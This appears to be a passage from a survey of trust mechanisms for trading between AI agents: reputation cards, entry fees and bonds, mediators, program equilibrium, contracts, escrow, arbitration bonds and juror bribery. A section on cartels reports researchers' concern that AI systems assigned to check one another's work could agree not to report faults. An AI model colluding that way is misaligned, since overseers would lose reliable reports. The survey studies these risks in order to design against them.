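The limit also blocks honest trade. In a sample of payments on the same network, 44% could not have gone through by any route, because the participants had not extended each other enough trust. Even the loosest settings tested admitted only half of these payments. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the same settings admitted every payment. A payment over a single direct link, which should be common between regular partners, costs about 4 to 21 cents to authorise.

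Zhang and colleagues say that the limit applies to the money at risk at one moment, not to losses over time. Cheats can earn more capacity by making honest sales, then steal up to the new limit. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the capacity and buyers can lose the same amount again. This is likely with bad address files, because the buyer may not discover the errors until letters are returned.

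AgentValve also relies on buyers to report whether the work was good, and nobody checks their complaints. A malicious buyer can therefore destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about honest sellers, though the system limits this damage in proportion to what the attacker has paid honest sellers. The system also relies on a set of honest "trust roots", where trust in the network begins. Given what Douceur, Cheng and Friedman proved, any open system probably needs something similar.

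### A good record at the wrong task

Even a genuine record may cover the wrong skill. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, compare two hypothetical programming agents. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by human experts. A customer wants an audit of a program that holds $10 million. An overall score would probably favour the first agent, although its record is little evidence that it can find security flaws. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise warns that an agent with a high overall reputation may not be trustworthy enough for a particular high-stakes task.

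Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. The card gives more weight to recent results and to results that passed a demanding check, so expert review counts for more than an automated scan. An agent with little on its card could put up more collateral or begin with less important tasks. They have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that no standard way exists to measure how demanding a check is.

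Keeping a separate reputation card for each type of task makes sense for judging skill, but it weakens the deterrent against cheating. An agent with five cards starts without a history on each, and if a fraud marks only one card, the agent risks only part of its future business. A better system might record skill separately for each type of task but show proven dishonesty on every card. A seller that failed to clean Japanese addresses may still be good at cleaning American ones, but a seller that took the money and disappeared is a risk on any task.

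### What it costs to make names last

An entry fee is the simplest remedy because nobody has to judge a dispute or learn who owns the agent. But the right fee depends on how much a cheat can take. A market for $20 address files needs a fee of a little over $12, and one for $2,000 jobs with the same margins needs more than $1,200.

A fee also burdens the poor more than the rich. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones do, and players stay for ten rounds on average. To deter the rich, the fee would have to be about 111 times the profit from an honest deal, but a poor player can expect to make only about 10 times that profit during its stay. Sharing the fees among existing members would compensate only those who stay long enough.

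A bond costs an honest newcomer less than an entry fee, because the newcomer gets the money back and loses only the use of it in the meantime. It still shuts out anyone who cannot raise the deposit. Friedman and Resnick also point out that a bond, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide when a member has forfeited it.

Tying each agent to a principal can spare some newcomers the dues, because buyers can judge a new agent by the record of the firm behind it, though this doesn't help a new firm. It also reduces privacy more than fees or bonds do, since those don't require a name. Friedman and Resnick mention online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal their identities. Linking an agent to the person it buys medicine or legal advice for could expose just as much.

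Accountability may not require a real name. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability usually fails online because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Moore (2018) similarly distinguishes how durable an identity is from how far it connects a person's conduct in different settings. An identity could last for years in one market without revealing its owner's name or what the owner does elsewhere.

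Friedman and Resnick describe a way to issue such identities, one per person in each market. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. An intermediary checks that this person has not had a pseudonym for this market before, and signs the envelope without opening it.
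3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the applicant takes out and shows to trading partners.

Cryptography can do the same with electronic messages. The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which pseudonym each person has, unless it can guess by watching which new name appears soon after a request. In the model, buyers can then trust newcomers, because anyone who cheats cannot return under a second name. This restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

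The system still has to establish that each applicant is a different person. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person to obtain an identity. Attending is a burden for newcomers, and someone could still pay others to collect identities for them. If each person had one identity for all online trade, a bad record would be hard to escape, but anyone could link that person's purchases and sales across every site.

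For AI agents, the credential would have to belong to a person, since software can be copied at will. Someone who runs a thousand agents could let them all share one record, and then one faulty agent would damage the reputation of the other 999, which would give the owner a reason to supervise them. Companies are harder to fit into the scheme, because one person can register several.

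## The theory of binding contracts and trusted mediators

Reputation deters cheating only if an agent expects to trade again under the same name. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can create and end AI agents at will, so an agent's promise may be "cheap talk". Binding contracts and mediators change what an agent gains by cheating in a single deal, so in theory they work even between strangers who will never meet again.

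### Letting a mediator choose

Take the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs and the mediator described earlier, which keeps the bargain for both players if both delegate to it and cheats on behalf of a lone delegator. Each player now has three options, with these payoffs:

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other keeps the bargain | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
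| Keeps the bargain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheats | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it beats cheating if the other player also delegates. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. Delegating and cheating bring the same payoff against a player who doesn't delegate, so even a small fee can make cheating the better choice. If the mediator charges 0.1, delegating beats cheating only if the other player is more than 10% likely to delegate.

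Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory. Their mediator acts for the players who ask it to and can base its choice on who they are, but it cannot force anyone to take part. In a mediated equilibrium, no player gains by withdrawing when everyone else delegates. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they showed that the mediator needs no information from players beyond their decision to delegate. They also showed that symmetric games, in which all players are in the same position, always have a mediated equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff.

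Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria that survive when a group of players withdraws together. Such equilibria rarely exist without a mediator, but *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits the two researchers with showing that several classes of mediator can guarantee them. This matters for AI agents because one principal may run hundreds of them and change what they all do at once.

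A mediator must also be able to act in the player's place. It can easily pay $20 on behalf of the buyer of the address file, but it can clean the addresses on the seller's behalf only if it controls the seller's software.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed that players submit programs that can read each other's code before they act. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge give the simplest example in *Program Equilibrium*, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

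Requiring identical code makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two will cheat each other. A sturdier program looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will keep the bargain, and cheats if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program keep the bargain if the length limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is surprising because the copies seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it will keep the bargain.

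The reasoning draws on Löb's theorem from logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If a short enough proof existed that both programs keep the bargain, both would find it and keep the bargain. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists.

A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that keeps the bargain unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other until one reaches the unconditional step, and then both keep the bargain. A program that always cheats earns 1 + 2ε against this program, or 1.1 if ε is 5%. Simulation is harder to use with three players, because each simulation then starts almost two more on average, and their number can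 grow without limit.

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is only 1, so some of these equilibria are very unfair. A seller could submit a program that cheats half the time if the buyer's program always keeps the bargain, and every time otherwise. A buyer whose program always keeps the bargain then averages 1 and the seller 2.5, but the buyer can't do better by changing its program. Kalai and colleagues proved a similar result in 2010 for conditional commitments generally, such as a shop's promise to match any rival's lower price.

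Language-model agents rarely allow this kind of inspection. Duclaux and colleagues observe that an agent can often only send queries to another agent, or may know little more than which company made it. Even with full access, nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave in a deal, and the agent would also need assurance that the code it read is the code that will run. Smart contracts suit the idea better because those on the Ethereum blockchain can examine each other, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes. Agents could therefore use program equilibrium for the small programs that control their money, even if they can't use it for themselves.

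### Paying for a breach

Suppose both players sign a contract under which a cheat pays 2 to an honest partner:

| Player's choice | Other keeps the bargain | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bargain | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Cheats | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Keeping the bargain is now better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would have this effect. If neither side in the address-cleaning case could see the other's move, the payment would have to exceed $20, because a buyer gains that much by taking the file without paying. When the buyer pays first, only the seller can still cheat, and a payment over $12 is enough.

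But signing is voluntary. A player who expects the other to sign does better by signing too, getting 2 instead of 1. If the other refuses, signing achieves nothing, so both refusing and then cheating is also an equilibrium.

Each player might instead make a binding promise of payment without asking the other to agree. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises can fail to prevent cheating. Suppose that cheating an honest partner brings 3.5 instead of 3, and that each side has promised to pay the other 2 if it does so. The buyer can replace its promise with a new one, that it will cheat but pay the seller 1.1 for keeping the bargain anyway. The seller keeps the bargain, because cheating back would bring only 1. The buyer ends up with 2.4 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.5. The seller could do the same to the buyer, so no pair of promises can hold both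 to the bargain. At the original payoff of 3, the buyer would get slightly less than 2 this way and have no reason to try it, so the failure depends on how much a player gains by cheating.

Later researchers avoided the problem by having both players accept the whole contract before any of it takes effect. How the players reach agreement also affects who gains. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Haupt and colleagues found that some forms of contract with binding transfers leave only equilibria with the highest total payoff, though they may divide it unequally. Suppose one player makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse. The other accepts anything above the 1 it would get without a contract, so the proposer suggests honest dealing and keeps almost 3 of the total of 4. Proposing a contract with a lower total would reduce the proposer's own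 share.

### What the general theorem promises

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these results in one theorem. The theorem applies to any game with an equilibrium that some other set of actions would improve on for every player. In such a game, players can achieve the better payoffs in equilibrium if they have a mediator or can make contracts. If another round is likely enough, they can also achieve them by playing repeatedly with the same partners, or with changing partners if they can see detailed records of past play.

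The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. In the proof, all players follow the better plan until someone departs from it, then return to the original equilibrium.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and cheat. The theorem also does not predict which institution will work best in practice. In their experiments, language models cooperated far more with contracts than with reputation records.

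*Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, also by Monderer and Tennenholtz, suggests how to make the good equilibrium more likely. A third party can make an equilibrium's actions dominant by promising payments that it never has to make in that equilibrium. For example, a platform could promise 0.1 to any player who delegates to the mediator when the partner does not. Delegating would then beat cheating whatever the partner did, so everyone would delegate and the platform would pay nothing. If identities are cheap, though, someone could create two agents, have only one delegate, and collect 0.1 each time.

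### Who makes the mediator trustworthy

A mediator that acts for both sides could favour the one that bribes it. Players can tolerate some of this risk. In the address-cleaning case, the buyer gains $10 if the mediator is honest and loses $20 if it pays a seller that delivers nothing, so delegating is worthwhile if the chance of betrayal is below one in three. If the buyer's gain were only $1, the chance would have to be below about one in 21.

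Because the mediator's rule is public and nobody has to use the mediator, it should lose customers if it breaks the rule. But this deters it from taking a bribe only if customers would notice and it values its future business more than the bribe. Milgrom and colleagues could not fully solve the same problem for their law merchant.

A smart contract can carry out the published rule without an operator who could be bribed, at least where the rule concerns only money, but it still needs information about events outside the contract. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes strong mediators, which can verify what players report about themselves, from weak ones, which cannot. A smart contract that depends on the seller's word that the file is clean has the same limitation as a weak mediator. Program equilibrium may also require trust, since *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* describes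 Tennenholtz's version as having a third party that reveals the players' code.

### Binding agreements among cartels

Two sellers that agree to charge a high price also face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. A contract that stops a seller from cheating a buyer could also stop two sellers from undercutting each other, which would keep prices high for buyers.

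Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion. In their experiments, letting programs learn more about each other increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged as successful programs spread. They worry most that AI systems assigned to check one another's work could agree not to report faults. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde acknowledges that agents might collude at other people's expense and says evaluations should cover who benefits and who loses.

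Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a smart contract can enforce one without a court. Regulators would have to detect the agreement themselves, which is easier if its rule is public, because they can read it too. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes other researchers' scheme against collusion between language models, in which software monitors the market and imposes escalating penalties.

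Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much agents can know about one another. This would hinder cartels, but also buyers and sellers that wanted to use program equilibrium honestly. A platform could instead allow contracts between buyers and sellers while restricting those between rival sellers. It would need to know which agents were rivals and to make exceptions. For example, rival fishing fleets that agree to catch less may be saving the fishery or raising the price of fish, and the contract could look the same in both cases.

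### What contracts leave out

All these contracts assume that someone can establish who cheated. Real contracts are often incomplete, meaning they don't cover some situation that matters. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) collects several explanations from economics. Both parties may know a fact that neither can prove to a court. Clauses for unlikely events may cost more to write than they are worth, and some events are too complex to describe in advance. The parties may leave a term vague to keep their options open. A clause may also be too expensive to enforce.

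The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied who should control decisions that the contract leaves open. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises their finding that ownership and control rights affect the parties' incentives to make specific investments, which are worth much less outside the relationship. For instance, if the buyer can decide afterwards what "valid" means, the seller may not want to build a cleaning tool that only this buyer needs.

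Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events may still be able to foresee their payoffs and base a contract on those payoffs. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, which critics thought unrealistic. AI agents might come closer to such a commitment by putting their terms in a smart contract that neither can change.

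Huang and colleagues claim that incomplete contracts cause a loss that "no realistic mechanism can eliminate". In their model, a contract cannot distinguish certain situations, so it must apply the same rule to all of them even if they call for different actions. They define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the highest total payoff that self-interested players can reach in equilibrium. According to their theorem, this gap is always positive.

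The theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It supposes that under every available mechanism, there is a nonzero chance of situations in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. Self-interested players then reach a worse outcome, so the gap between their result and the best one follows immediately. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The guaranteed minimum gap may also be tiny, because it is the probability of the rarest situation multiplied by the smallest loss from a wrong choice. Ng and Shen cite the theorem as if it applied to all incomplete contracts, which is more than it proves.

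Huang and colleagues' supporting results are more informative because they identify conditions under which the assumption holds. One is that honest work and cheating leave the same evidence. Suppose cleaning the file properly costs the seller $12, running a crude script costs $2, and nobody can tell the resulting files apart. Any bonus or fine must then be the same for both, so the seller always earns $10 more by running the script.

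A contract can still deter cheating when the evidence is imperfect. Suppose it requires 98% of the records in a file to be valid, and fines the seller if a test of 100 records finds four or more bad ones. A file that is 98% valid fails this test about 14% of the time, and one that is 96% valid fails about 57% of the time. If delivering the worse file saves the seller $5, a fine of $12 is just enough to make that unprofitable. But a seller whose files are exactly 98% valid will still pay the fine on about one file in seven, an average of $1.70 per file.

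The other condition is a limit on penalties. If a seller gains $12 by cheating and the contract can take only $5 from it, better wording won't make cheating unprofitable. This is a serious problem for agents that hold little money and have no traceable principal.

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that care about others' payoffs as well as their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cheats an honest partner gains 1 but lowers the total payoff by 1, so a player that gives the total more weight than its own payoff will keep the bargain. Selfish agents can exploit such a player, however. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could read each other's code to check for this concern, but agents in an open market usually cannot see each other's code.

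Adjudication after the fact can close part of the gap without changing the agents' motives. An adjudicator can decide what "valid" meant in an unforeseen case, so the parties need not write a clause for every possibility. It can also order a thorough check of a disputed file when checking every file that way would cost too much. A seller that expects this has a reason to do the work properly even where the contract doesn't specify how. But an adjudicator can't tell honest work from cheating if both leave the same evidence, and it can't make a seller with an empty account pay.

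## The theory of escrow, bonds and paid arbitrators

Escrow and bonds protect against a losing party that can't pay by collecting the money before anything goes wrong. Someone must still decide who gets the money, at a cost that makes sense for a $20 job.

### What happens to money in escrow

Most escrow designs take a payment through the same few states. For the address file they would be:

1. **Agree.** Buyer and seller sign the terms. In the design in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), both signatures cover a hash of the agreement, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it.
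2. **Fund.** The buyer pays $20 into the escrow, where neither side can spend it.
3. **Deliver.** The seller sends the file.
4. **Accept or dispute.** The buyer approves the file or objects to it.
5. **Decide.** If the buyer objects, an evaluator judges whether the file meets the terms.
6. **Release or refund.** The escrow pays the seller or returns the money to the buyer.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the last step in the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow that AI agents already use. If the job succeeds, the escrow pays the seller the price minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or the deadline passes, it refunds the buyer.

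Without an evaluator, escrow only shifts the incentive to cheat from one party to the other. If the buyer's approval releases the money, the seller can't take $20 for nothing, but a buyer that already has the file can withhold approval and get $30 of value without paying. If the arrival of any file releases the money, the seller can send junk. A deadline for approval doesn't solve this. If the seller gets paid when the buyer doesn't respond in time, it can send junk and hope the buyer isn't paying attention. If the buyer gets a refund instead, it can keep the file and wait for the deadline to pass.

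The problem disappears if a program can check the work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a family's agent that hires a travel agency's agent to organise a trip. A secure program holds both the payment and the family's passport. To collect its fee, the agency's agent must submit a mathematical proof that it has met the contract's terms. The program checks the proof and rejects a claim made too early. Once the trip is booked and the visa has come through, the program pays without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the deadline comes first, it refunds them. Neither side has anything to withhold, but both must agree beforehand that the clauses match what they intend and that the program's information is reliable. For the address file, such a proof could show that the addresses are correctly formatted, but not that mail reaches them.

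### Deposits from both sides

Dual-deposit escrow is meant to work without an evaluator by making both parties lose money if the deal fails. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), a paper about verified software, uses a simple version as an example. Each side deposits twice the price, which is $40 for the $20 address file. When the buyer confirms delivery, it gets $20 back and the seller gets $60. If the buyer never confirms, the money stays locked up. A buyer that cares only about money will therefore confirm to get its $20 back.

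But the buyer's silence costs the seller $60, which leaves the seller open to extortion. The buyer can demand $30 for its confirmation, and the seller is better off paying. Larger deposits make the threat more expensive to carry out, but they also increase what the seller would pay to avoid it.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, added a way to check complaints about digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the product and pays a deposit, and the buyer pays the price plus a deposit. The seller then sends the product, encrypted and digitally signed. If the buyer complains, it must submit what it received, and the contract hashes this and compares the result with the published hash. If the hashes differ, the seller loses its deposit and the buyer gets all its money back. If they match, the seller receives the price and the buyer loses its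 deposit.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honest dealing is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits. That kind of equilibrium excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out, and extortion depends on such threats. A silent buyer still locks up everyone's money in their contract, which with deposits of $20 costs the buyer $20 and the seller $40. They acknowledge that they did not cover parties willing to lose money to hurt the other side.

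Software can make such threats believable, because an agent can hand its next move to a smart contract that it cannot change. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack of this kind on a simplified version of the contract. The seller commits to sending a wrong file unless the buyer first commits to complaining about a good one. Suppose the deposits are $5. The buyer gains $10 from a normal deal, $5 if it falsely complains about a good file, and nothing if it receives a wrong file and gets a refund. The buyer therefore agrees to complain falsely and lose its deposit. The seller gains nothing, so the attack requires some malice, and it also requires the seller to commit first.

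Even without an attack, the contract would not suit the address file, because the buyer must know the hash of the right product in advance, and nobody can compute the hash of a cleaned file before cleaning it. If the seller cleaned the file first and published its hash, a match would show that the buyer had received that file, but not that 98% of its records were valid.

### An arbitrator who makes mistakes

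*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) proposes a contract for trading goods that no program can check. It uses an arbitrator only if the parties disagree. The buyer puts the price in escrow, and the seller delivers. To dispute the delivery, the buyer must add a bond. The seller can then give in or contest the dispute by posting an equal bond. If the seller gives in, the buyer gets back both the price and the bond. If the seller contests, the arbitrator decides who wins. The winner receives the price and its own bond, and the loser's bond pays the arbitrator. If either party doesn't respond in time, the contract settles in the other's favor.

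The arbitrator makes the wrong decision with probability g. A seller that delivered nothing might still contest the dispute, hoping for a mistake. It would win the payment p with probability g and otherwise lose its bond B, so it would lose money on average if B is more than pg/(1 − g). An honest seller also risks its bond, and it will contest a false dispute only if B is less than p(1 − g)/g. The bond therefore has to be between these two values to deter dishonest sellers but not honest ones.

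If the winner takes the loser's bond as well, a party in the wrong gains p + B when the arbitrator errs and loses B when it does not. Cheating then does not pay if

g(p + B) ≤ (1 − g)B, or B ≥ pg/(1 − 2g)

Schwartzbach's theorem for this version uses the same formula but adds a safety margin, ε, to the numerator, because a cheat breaks even at exactly the minimum. The dollar figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to the $20 file and are not in the paper itself.

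| Arbitrator's error rate | Bond if the loser's bond pays the arbitrator | Bond if the winner takes the loser's bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Between $2.22 and $180 | At least $2.50 |
| 30% | Between $8.57 and $46.67 | At least $15 |
| 50% | None works | None works |

The same minimums apply to a buyer that received a good file and disputes it anyway. When such a buyer loses, the paper's payoff omits the value of the file it keeps, but including that value doesn't change the required bond. Letting the winner take both bonds also removes the upper limit on the bond, because an honest party is more likely to gain a bond than to lose one, but someone else then has to pay the arbitrator.

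Schwartzbach also considered an arbitrator that ignores the evidence and tosses a coin. If the loser forfeits its bond to the arbitrator, a bond equal to the price makes a cheating party indifferent between contesting and giving in. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but nobody has a positive reason to choose it.

These results depend on knowing the error rate. If the parties post $2.50 because they expect 10% errors and the true rate is 30%, a false dispute earns $5 on average. An average rate can also mislead, because a cheat can choose which cases to contest. A file that is only 96% valid passes the earlier test of 100 records about 43% of the time, so if the arbitrator relies on that test, stopping the seller from contesting would take a bond of about $61. Testing 1,000 records and allowing 30 bad ones would reduce the file's chance of passing to about 6% and the bond to less than $2. Better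 evidence can therefore replace a large bond, if the parties can afford the test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests making tests cheaper by dividing a job until each part is small and definite enough to verify.

Landis and Schwartzbach found that the attack on dual deposits fails against this contract, partly because a seller that forces the buyer into a false dispute might lose it if the arbitrator makes a mistake.

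### Letting claims stand unless someone objects

Under optimistic settlement, a claim such as "this file meets the standard" stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. Both the claimant and any challenger post a bond. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes this for AI agents, with a panel of humans or agents to judge challenges.

The method is already common in optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions outside a blockchain and post the results to it. The challenge period is usually seven days, according to *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023). Under such a rule, an agent that delivered a $20 file every minute would have more than $200,000 awaiting release at any time. A shorter period would reduce this sum, but errors that appear only when letters come back would be found too late to challenge.

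A more basic difficulty, called the verifier's dilemma, is that checking costs money and brings a reward only when someone has cheated. If nobody cheats, checkers stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) shows that there is no equilibrium in which the checker always checks and nobody cheats. Instead, one side checks at random and the other cheats at random, at rates where neither can gain by changing its behavior.

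The same reasoning applies to the address file. Suppose the seller posts a $20 bond and the buyer can check the file for $2. If the file is worthless, a buyer who checks gets its $20 back plus the seller's bond, $40 in total. Checking is therefore worth $2 only if the seller cheats at least 5% of the time. The seller makes $8 if it is honest, gains $20 if it cheats unnoticed and loses $20 if caught, so it is willing to cheat unless the buyer checks more than 30% of files. If the seller cheats 5% of the time and the buyer checks 30% of files, cheating goes undetected in 3.5% of deals. Doubling the bond reduces cheating to about 3.3%, but the buyer then checks only 20% of files, so undetected cheating falls only to 2.7%.

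Landis reaches the same general conclusion but exaggerates the problem. In the paper's example, cheating brings in 24 times the stake, a check costs a twenty-fourth of the stake, and a successful challenger receives half of it. Landis reports an equilibrium in which only about 70% of claims are honest, but this is not an equilibrium, because a checker would then do better to check every claim. For the same example, Mamageishvili and Felten's method gives an equilibrium in which one claim in twelve is dishonest and 96% of claims are checked.

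Adding checkers can make false claims more common, because successful challengers share the reward and each can hope that another will do the work. In an example from Mamageishvili and Felten's model, where a check costs $1 and the bond is $1 million, one claim in 1.1 million is false with a single checker and about one in 290,000 with twelve. But a group is harder to bribe. *Calyx* (2025), a design for a private rollup, requires the reward for exposing a cheat, minus the cost of doing so, to exceed the value at risk divided by the number of checkers. With $1,000 at risk and ten checkers, a thief can pay each of them up to $100 for silence, so exposing the theft must earn a checker more than $100 after costs. This assumes that the checkers are independent. If one principal runs all ten, the thief has to reach only one agreement.

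If agents can easily create new identities, a cheat can also challenge its own claim. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) points out that if challengers receive 90% of a forfeited bond, a cheat that wins the challenge through a second account loses only 10%, or $2 on a $20 bond. The contract still rejects the false claim, but the honest checker gets nothing and has less reason to check next time. Destroying half of every forfeited bond would raise the cheat's loss to $10 but also halve the reward for honest challengers. Lee shows that a cheat can recover money even without a second account, by auctioning a guarantee that the highest bidder's challenge will finish first. Rival challengers bid away nearly all of the reward, since they would otherwise get nothing. Lee proposes delaying rewards and having challengers submit sealed challenges.

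Other remedies pay for checking even when everyone is honest:

- **Random checks.** A platform could inspect claims itself. For the address file with a $20 bond, checking just over 30% would deter cheating. Landis notes that where the possible theft is far larger than the stake, the platform would have to check almost everything.
- **Planted errors.** The platform could make false claims on purpose, so that checkers always have something to find. Someone must pay the bonds this forfeits, and checkers might learn to look only at claims from the platform.
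- **Hidden rewards.** Landis suggests prizes that only a real check would reveal. In an address file, these could be a few records that the platform knows to be bad.
- **Proof of work done.** Mamageishvili and Felten would require checkers to report their results at random, under a rule that lets them find out whether a report is due only by doing the whole computation.

A buyer needs such schemes less because it suffers the loss if it doesn't check. They matter more when the checker is a stranger with no interest in the file.

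### Jurors paid to agree

A program can usually settle a challenge to a rollup by repeating a computation, but a challenge to an address file may need a juror's judgment. An anonymous juror paid a fixed fee can vote at random and keep the money. Schelling-point voting addresses this by paying jurors only if they vote with the majority. Schwartzbach explains the idea with two people who must pick the same one of four squares without talking. If one square is black and the others are white, both will probably pick the black one. Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, uses this method on the assumption that each juror will expect the others to vote for the truth. Schwartzbach found no study of how often its jurors were wrong.

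Jurors who are paid for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that is easier to agree on than the truth. If reading the evidence takes an hour and most past cases went to the buyer, jurors can collect their pay by always choosing the buyer. Jurors that run the same language model may also agree because they make the same mistake.

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) models jurors who care only about their pay minus the effort they make. A juror who makes no effort is right half the time. Effort makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed jurors less accurate, and nobody knows which jurors are which. The designer can base each juror's pay on the share of the panel that voted the same way.

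Two of their results apply however the designer sets the payments. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort, because studying the case doesn't help a juror match others who vote at random. Also, every equilibrium that usually produces the right verdict has a mirror image that produces the wrong one just as often, in which the jurors who respond to the evidence, whether by following it or voting against it, reverse their votes. Payments based only on agreement don't favor the accurate equilibrium over its mirror image.

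But they also prove that a designer who knows how effort affects accuracy can efficiently compute the lowest payments that make a chosen level of accuracy an equilibrium. If jurors vote independently and are right more often than not, the chance of a wrong verdict then falls exponentially as the panel grows.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors who adjusted to one another's votes over 50 rounds, to see which equilibrium they might reach. When the reward was too small, verdicts were close to random. Above a threshold, verdicts were usually right if most jurors were well informed and usually wrong if most were misinformed, so raising the reward can also make a misinformed panel more reliably wrong. Jurors also had to begin with enough effort, or their votes became random. Payments designed to make 75% of jurors vote correctly often failed when only about half were well informed,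 because the 75% equilibrium was unstable.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Even a well-informed panel may be open to bribery. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme by Andrew Miller that exploits the reward for agreement. Suppose jurors earn $1 for voting with the majority. A dishonest seller promises $1.01 to any juror who votes for it and ends up in the minority, but nothing if its side wins.

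| Juror's vote | Most others vote for the buyer | Most others vote for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| For the buyer (true) | $1 | $0 |
| For the seller (false), no bribe | $0 | $1 |
| For the seller (false), with the bribe | $1.01 | $1 |

With the bribe, a juror earns more by voting for the seller, however the others vote. If every juror therefore votes for the seller, the seller wins and pays nothing. On a panel of five, at most two jurors can be in the minority, so the seller risks only $2.02 to win a $20 dispute.

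Jurors have to believe a briber's promise to pay, but a smart contract can guarantee payment. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) study contracts that automatically pay a bribe when the people who maintain a blockchain perform a verifiable act. A public vote is just as easy to verify, so similar contracts could bribe jurors.

Larger juror deposits make bribery harder. Under a proposal by Paul Sztorc, which Buterin describes, jurors in the minority lose more money the closer the vote is, up to their whole deposit. A briber must then offer enough to cover the deposit as well as the reward. The bribe still costs nothing if it succeeds, but the briber has to show that it could pay far more. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) concedes that many such systems are secure only against attackers below a certain size.

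Jurors could also try to exploit the bribe by arranging for 51% to vote for the truth, so that the other 49% collect it. But each juror in the majority would earn more by switching to the bribed side, so the plan fails. If the honest buyer makes the same offer for truthful votes, every juror would rather be in the minority, and the verdict becomes close to a coin toss.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that the simple voting scheme may be "somewhat resistant" even without additions. It also discusses paying jurors in a token that should lose value if the court proves corrupt, as the UMA protocol does. Buterin acknowledges that such schemes may survive in practice if enough people value honesty for its own sake. There is less reason to expect this of AI agents whose principals have told them to maximise income.

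### Appeals and larger panels

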